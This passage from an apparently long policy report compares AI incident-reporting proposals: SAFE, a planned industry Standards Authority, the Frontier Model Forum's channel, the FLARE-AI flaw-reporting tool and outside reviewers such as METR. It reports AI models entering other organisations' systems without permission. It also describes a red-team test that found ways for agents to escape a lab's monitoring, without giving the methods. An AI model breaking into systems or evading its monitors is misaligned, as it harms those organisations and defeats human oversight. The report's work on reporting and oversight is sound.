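Google confirmed its incidents about three weeks after a public account would have been due. Whether SAFE would have forced it to speak sooner depends on how "when appropriate" is interpreted. Google had decided that its incidents did not require public disclosure, and it could have made the same argument to SAFE. The confidential report would have been harder to avoid, because Gemini had entered other organisations' systems without permission. SAFE's analysts could then have counted Google's cases, even if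 the public had not heard of them.

SAFE would not have warned the other labs faster. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. If Irregular had belonged to SAFE, its confidential report would have been due on 31 July, by which time Anthropic had already published the cause. When the fault is at a shared supplier, a phone call from the supplier is quicker than an exchange that collects reports and looks for patterns. The exchange is more useful when several companies have the same fault but no common supplier.

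The larger delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and Google's in May, and a reporting deadline cannot start until somebody notices an incident. Anthropic found its incidents quickly once it looked because it still had the records of its test runs. A lab that has deleted its logs cannot check them when a rival discloses a fault, so the rule about preserving evidence may do more to help labs learn from incidents than any of SAFE's deadlines.

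The timetable OpenAI set itself in September is stricter than SAFE's for most cases but has no fixed limit for complicated ones. SAFE would give those a 30-day limit, at least in principle.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on an industry standards body with Anthropic and Google, the other two labs missing from the alliance. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

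FINRA is a private organisation that brokers pay for. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join, and its examiners can fine or expel them from the business. Members must report certain violations and complaints within 30 days. Each year FINRA also publishes common failings its examiners have found, so other firms can look for the same ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and supervises its work.

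Writing in the legal publication Lawfare in April, Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised version for AI. Google adopted the structure in June, and Hassabis called in July for an industry-funded body with federal supervision. The labs' leaders disagreed at the time. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the FAA for aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis wanted reviews that began voluntarily and could later become a condition of selling a model.

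By late September, the three companies had settled on a Standards Authority for frontier AI, a weaker plan than any of these proposals. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

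According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, the White House told the labs to agree among themselves before the government went further. Their working group wanted the Authority to support outside testing of models before release, certify auditors, and define how labs should carry out their existing safety promises. The Authority would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the government's own testing centre.

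So the planned remit includes incident reporting, but it may not include sharing the lessons. It is unclear from these accounts whether reports would go to the Authority, the public or other labs, or whether anyone would turn them into warnings. A common reporting standard would still help outsiders compare incidents, because every lab would describe them in the same way, but it would not by itself get a warning to a competitor.

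The Authority's powers are also unclear. FINRA can punish brokers because they cannot easily do business without belonging to it, and because the government backs its authority. A lab could presumably leave a voluntary body to avoid a severe penalty. The three labs would also have to consider antitrust law, which made it harder for the chemical industry to punish members of Responsible Care.

### Who would write the Authority's rules

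Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the three labs, so Gomez has an interest too, but his concern is reasonable. Small companies would need lawyers, security teams and contacts in government to get through a complicated certification process, and large labs already have these.

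The working group's reported plans make the danger less immediate. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. At first, the standards would mostly burden the founders themselves. The danger would grow if governments or large customers began to require certification, because everyone else would then have to meet rules the founders had written.

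Leaving Meta out would also make the Authority less useful for learning from incidents. The same fault at Irregular affected Meta and the three founders, so a reporting rule that applied only to the founders would have missed one of the four affected labs. Developers of open models also have failures to report, and outsiders are already finding some of them, as the test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed.

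One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new body would solve much, arguing that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The Forum's own record is a reason to take this criticism seriously. It had existed for three years by the summer of 2026, but when the incidents at Irregular became known, the useful warning came through the contractor.

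### The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary channel

In May 2026, the Forum published a brief that separates *information sharing* from *incident reporting*. Sharing is a continuing exchange about risks among labs, researchers and governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the same month, describes the purpose of sharing as collective learning and prevention. Reporting is a formal notice to a government body about an incident that qualifies under its rules. Labs would therefore share a near miss that did not qualify through voluntary channels, if they shared it at all.

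The division may let engineers talk more freely about a strange result, since nobody is deciding whether it broke a law. They can also discuss it before they understand it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of a developer that briefs officials on a new capability or on early findings from its own attempts to attack a model. A formal report would come too late to serve this purpose.

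However, the Forum's proposal leaves each lab to decide which near misses to share. Google's incidents fell below the threshold in California's law, so sharing them would have been voluntary. Google's public conduct suggests how a lab may use that freedom. The Forum's directors work for labs that would find a duty to share near misses inconvenient, so their preference for voluntary sharing is unsurprising. Under SAFE, by contrast, members are expected to report certain near misses to a body outside government.

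On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons listed mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the regulation of AI. The list, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also includes independent checks of safety claims and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter for incident reporting because a near miss has no victim to complain, and often only the lab's staff know about it.

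### FLARE-AI and reports from outsiders

SAFE, the Standards Authority and the Forum all rely heavily on companies to report their own problems. FLARE-AI, which three researchers released in July 2026, lets anyone report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), people usually report a flaw to one company even when it affects all of the companies. FLARE-AI is meant to send a single report to everyone who needs it.

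If a user finds a prompt that makes one chatbot ignore its safeguards, the same prompt may work on four others. She might report it only to the company whose chatbot she was using, and that company has little commercial reason to tell the others. With FLARE-AI, a single report from her would reach all five companies. Because she has nothing to hide, the scheme avoids the main reason labs keep quiet.

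A tool of this kind might have helped Hugging Face in July, when it did not know whose model had broken into its systems. Hugging Face could have sent one message asking all frontier labs to search their logs. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the break-in to its own model. A direct request might have shortened that delay if OpenAI's staff had known where to look.

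In July 2026 FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. If it grows, its operators will have to deal with duplicates and false alarms, which could make serious reports harder to find. They will also need to decide how widely to send a dangerous report, because each additional company that receives it before the flaw is fixed increases the risk of a leak.

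Outsiders can also only report what they notice, and the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. FLARE-AI is best suited to flaws in widely used products and much less suited to mistakes in a lab's private tests.

### Reviewers who work with several labs

Outside reviewers can see more if a lab gives them access. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, examined OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an agent to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since begun monitoring these runs for its most capable models.

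Two days before publishing those results, METR released a review of Anthropic's risk assessment of its own models. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR therefore knew about monitoring weaknesses at two competing labs within the same week.

A reviewer who works with two labs could use what they learn at each to help the other without breaking a confidence. For example, a reviewer who has seen one lab forget to monitor its training runs will ask about training runs at the next. INPO uses inspectors from other utilities partly for this reason. Any lab could also have read about the gap at OpenAI in the published part of METR's findings and checked itself for the same gap that day.

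The lab decides what a reviewer sees and how much of it the reviewer may publish. When METR assessed how fast AI research was speeding up at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible. Technical details that explain a failure can also reveal how a lab works, so a reviewer's best lessons may be the hardest to share.

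A shared reviewer can spread mistakes as well as lessons. Irregular served four labs, and its one fault affected all of them. If every lab relied on METR and METR overlooked a danger, they would all miss it. METR's independence will also matter more if the Standards Authority goes ahead, because the working group reportedly considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among others, as a scientific adviser. It is unclear whether anyone had approached her.

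### A joint disclosure about cryptography

In December Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they could make a difficult announcement together. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, then on 5 December published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Both also brought forward their own move to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect.

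The joint statement was about a finding in other people's mathematics, and neither lab had to admit a mistake. If anything, it was good publicity for both, because it showed what their models could do. Announcing the discovery together also kept each lab from looking slower or more reckless than the other. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the labs would report their accidents jointly, as is their cooperation against companies that copied their models.

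The procedure could still work for some accidents. A lab that discovers a dangerous fault in a shared tool could tell those able to repair it, announce that the fault exists and withhold the details until the repair is ready. A joint statement seems less likely when only one lab has failed, since its rival would gain little from joining. Anthropic and OpenAI were in a more equal position at the end of July, because the same contractor's fault had affected both. They published their accounts separately, five days apart, though Anthropic may not have known about OpenAI's case when it published.

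### Comparing the proposals

| | Neutrality | Legal protection for reports | Inspection | Sanctions | Lessons returned to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Linux Foundation as host, no single vendor in control | No formal safe harbour | None announced, though it would review reported incidents | None announced | Shared tests, detection rules and advice |
| Standards Authority | Three labs as founders, no government oversight | None announced | Certified auditors, perhaps its own tests | Not set out | Not set out |
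| Frontier Model Forum | Directors from six competing companies | Partial, under the 2015 law on cyber threats | None announced | None announced | Private exchange among members |
| FLARE-AI | Researchers who sell no frontier model | None announced | None | None | One report to every participating recipient |
| Outside reviewers such as METR | Independent, but reliant on labs for access | Depends on the terms with each lab | Yes, by invitation | Public criticism | Published findings, after redactions |

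None of the proposals combines the features that made INPO effective: inspections of every member, and an insurer and a regulator able to act on the results. The Standards Authority could come closest if its auditors examine how labs actually run their tests and if losing its certificate would seriously harm a lab. SAFE has a much better plan for making reports useful to competitors. A statute could fix the lack of legal protection more easily than a private agreement could, because companies cannot promise one another that a court will not order them to hand over a report.

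If several schemes ran at once, a lab might report an attack to the Forum, an intrusion to SAFE and an audit result to the Standards Authority, while a user submitted a related flaw through FLARE-AI. Each recipient would hold only part of the pattern, as the separate holders of flight data did before the 2025 collision near Washington. The schemes would need a common format for reports and permission to share them with one another.

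SAFE and the Standards Authority have an obvious reason to work together. SAFE has a process for learning from incidents, but three of the labs with the most to report are not members. Those labs are planning the Authority and have not announced a process for it to share lessons. The Authority could require its members to send their reports to SAFE. The labs would then be giving records of their failures to an exchange whose backers campaign for open models. They might accept this more readily if the Linux Foundation separated the exchange from the alliance.
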